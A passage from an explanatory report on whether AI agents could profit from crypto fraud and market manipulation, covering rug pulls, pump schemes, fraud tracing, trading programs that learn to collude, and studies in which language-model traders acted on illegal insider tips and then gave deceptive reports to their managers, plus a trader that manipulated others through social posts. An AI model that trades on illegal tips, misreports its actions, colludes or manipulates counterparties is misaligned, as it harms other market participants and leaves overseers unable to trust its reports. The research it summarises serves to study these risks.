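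Fraudsters compete for victims. For *Catching the Rug*, Li (2026) collected 6.4 million new Solana tokens over seven months, about 30,000 a day, and the vast majority behaved like rug pulls within an hour. No buyer can look at more than a tiny fraction of them. Pump organisers also have to keep their followers' trust. *The Doge of Wall Street* (2021) notes that members resent organisers who buy so much before a pump that the price has already risen when it starts.

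Other traders also take a share of the profits from manipulation. *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad* (2026) describes bots that buy new Pump.fun tokens within seconds of creation, too fast for anyone who follows them to profit. Xu and Livshits trained a model to predict which coin organisers would pump next, and a simulated strategy based on it returned 60% in eleven weeks on small sums. A trader who uses such a strategy sells during the pump and takes money that the organiser wanted.

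Detection is also improving. Li's model identified likely rug pulls from the first five minutes of trading. Cernera and colleagues released a free tool that tests, before anyone buys a token, whether it can be resold. If wallets ran such checks automatically, fewer people would buy rigged tokens.

### Tracing, seizure and frozen funds

Blockchains keep a permanent public record, which helps investigators connect frauds that look unrelated. By tracing funds through only two transfers, Cernera and colleagues grouped 63% of the rigged-token operations into 70 clusters. One cluster included 27 operations that made $80,069 in 45 days. But linking addresses does not identify a person, and the researchers could not prove that the channels' administrators had created the tokens.

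In October 2024 US prosecutors charged 18 people and companies with manipulating crypto markets, after the FBI created its own token and hired suspected wash traders to promote it. The authorities seized more than $25 million. The issuers of the main stablecoins can also freeze coins at any address, which would shut down an agent that pays for its server with them.

Suppose a fraud earns G on average, and each one carries a chance q that the agent loses its whole bankroll W. Fraud stops paying when

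$$q > \frac{G}{G+W}$$

With a gain of $2,700 and a bankroll of $10,000, q would have to exceed 21%. But even at a risk of 5% per operation, an agent that carried out 27 operations would have only a 25% chance of keeping its money throughout.

Prison is a large part of the penalty people face for market manipulation and fraud. A court cannot imprison a program, so an agent without an identifiable owner could lose only its funds, its server or its access to a model. The law would therefore deter an agent's owner more than the agent itself.

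### Trading programs that learn to collude

Programs can also learn to keep profits high at other traders' expense without being instructed to. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $100 is worth $110, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by $1. If each buys the amount that earns the most given the other's purchase, they buy 3,333 shares each and make $11,111 each. If both buy only 2,500, they make $12,500 each. But either could make $14,063 by buying 3,750 while the other buys 2,500, so they normally don't both stick to 2,500.

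In the simulations, each program kept a table of estimated values, Q, for every order size x in every market situation s. After each trade it updated one entry:

$$Q(s,x) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,x) + \alpha\left[\pi + \rho \max_{x'} Q(s',x')\right]$$

Here π is the profit from the trade, s′ is the next situation, ρ is the weight on future profit, and α sets the speed of learning. The programs could not communicate, yet their profits settled between the competitive level and the level of a perfect cartel.

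Dou and colleagues found two reasons why the programs traded cautiously. When prices contained little random noise, the programs learned to trade gently until the price moved sharply, and then all traded aggressively for a while, which punished any program that had bought too much. When there was more noise, a large order sometimes lost a lot of money by chance. The program then rated large orders poorly and rarely tried them again, so it never learned that they were profitable on average. The researchers call the first cause "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

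Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires a secret agreement, which the Wharton paper itself rules out. The dispute is partly about the word "collusion", but it matters legally. Dou and colleagues point out that antitrust enforcement looks for communication or shared intent, so profits of this kind may be lawful.

The result offers little to a newcomer. The simulated traders received private information about the asset's value in every round, and collusion can only increase the profit from such an advantage. The programs also needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle on their strategies. At one round per second, that would take between eight months and about 1,600 years, although a firm could train them in a simulation first.

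Language models may need much less practice. Ren and colleagues describe experiments in which GPT-4 agents setting prices for competing firms quickly reached prices above the competitive level. In simulated auctions, sellers colluded much more when they could message each other. Ren and colleagues found few studies of agents trading together in live markets, so it is unclear how often agents collude when trading real money.

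### What models did without being told to

In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn put GPT-4 in charge of a simulated portfolio, told it the company was under pressure, and gave it an illegal tip about a coming merger. GPT-4 traded on the tip in most runs and usually hid the reason from its manager.

In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on seven models with downloadable weights. No prompt told the models to use the tip or lie about it, although some told them to maximise profit or be ruthless. Single models traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs, and teams of three agents in 68.2%. About nine in ten of these trades led to a deceptive report. In the highest-pressure scenario, which the paper calls existential, teams traded on the tip in 95.6% of runs. This is worrying because self-funding agents face similar pressure whenever money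 runs short.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that the original experiment does not show that GPT-4 formed its own intention to deceive, because the model was continuing a story the researchers had set up. The wording of the instructions also changed the results a lot, which is a good reason not to read the percentages as rates for real agents. But a false report would mislead a manager whether or not the model intended to deceive. The models in the newer test were also well behind the best of 2026, and neither experiment tested whether an agent could obtain a valuable tip by itself.

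An agent rewarded only for profit can also learn to manipulate others. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, gave a simulated trader control of a language model that posted on a social feed. The trader learned to influence another trader with its posts, which raised its profit by about 50%, according to Ren and colleagues. The model that sent strangers false invoices in Bottleneck Labs' real-world experiment was also not instructed to commit fraud.

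The profits from the pumps and abandoned tokens in this section went to people, who mostly used ordinary scripts. People also chose to sell the agent tokens whose holders lost heavily. These records show that fraud can be profitable, but not that a language model could run a fraud by itself, find victims and keep the money.

Training can make models less likely to deceive. Onyame and colleagues trained models on examples of honesty that did not involve trading. Teams of agents then made the illegal trade and kept lying about it under questioning in 15% of runs, down from 62%, and the models lost little ability on other tests. But an owner who wants a dishonest agent can download the original model.
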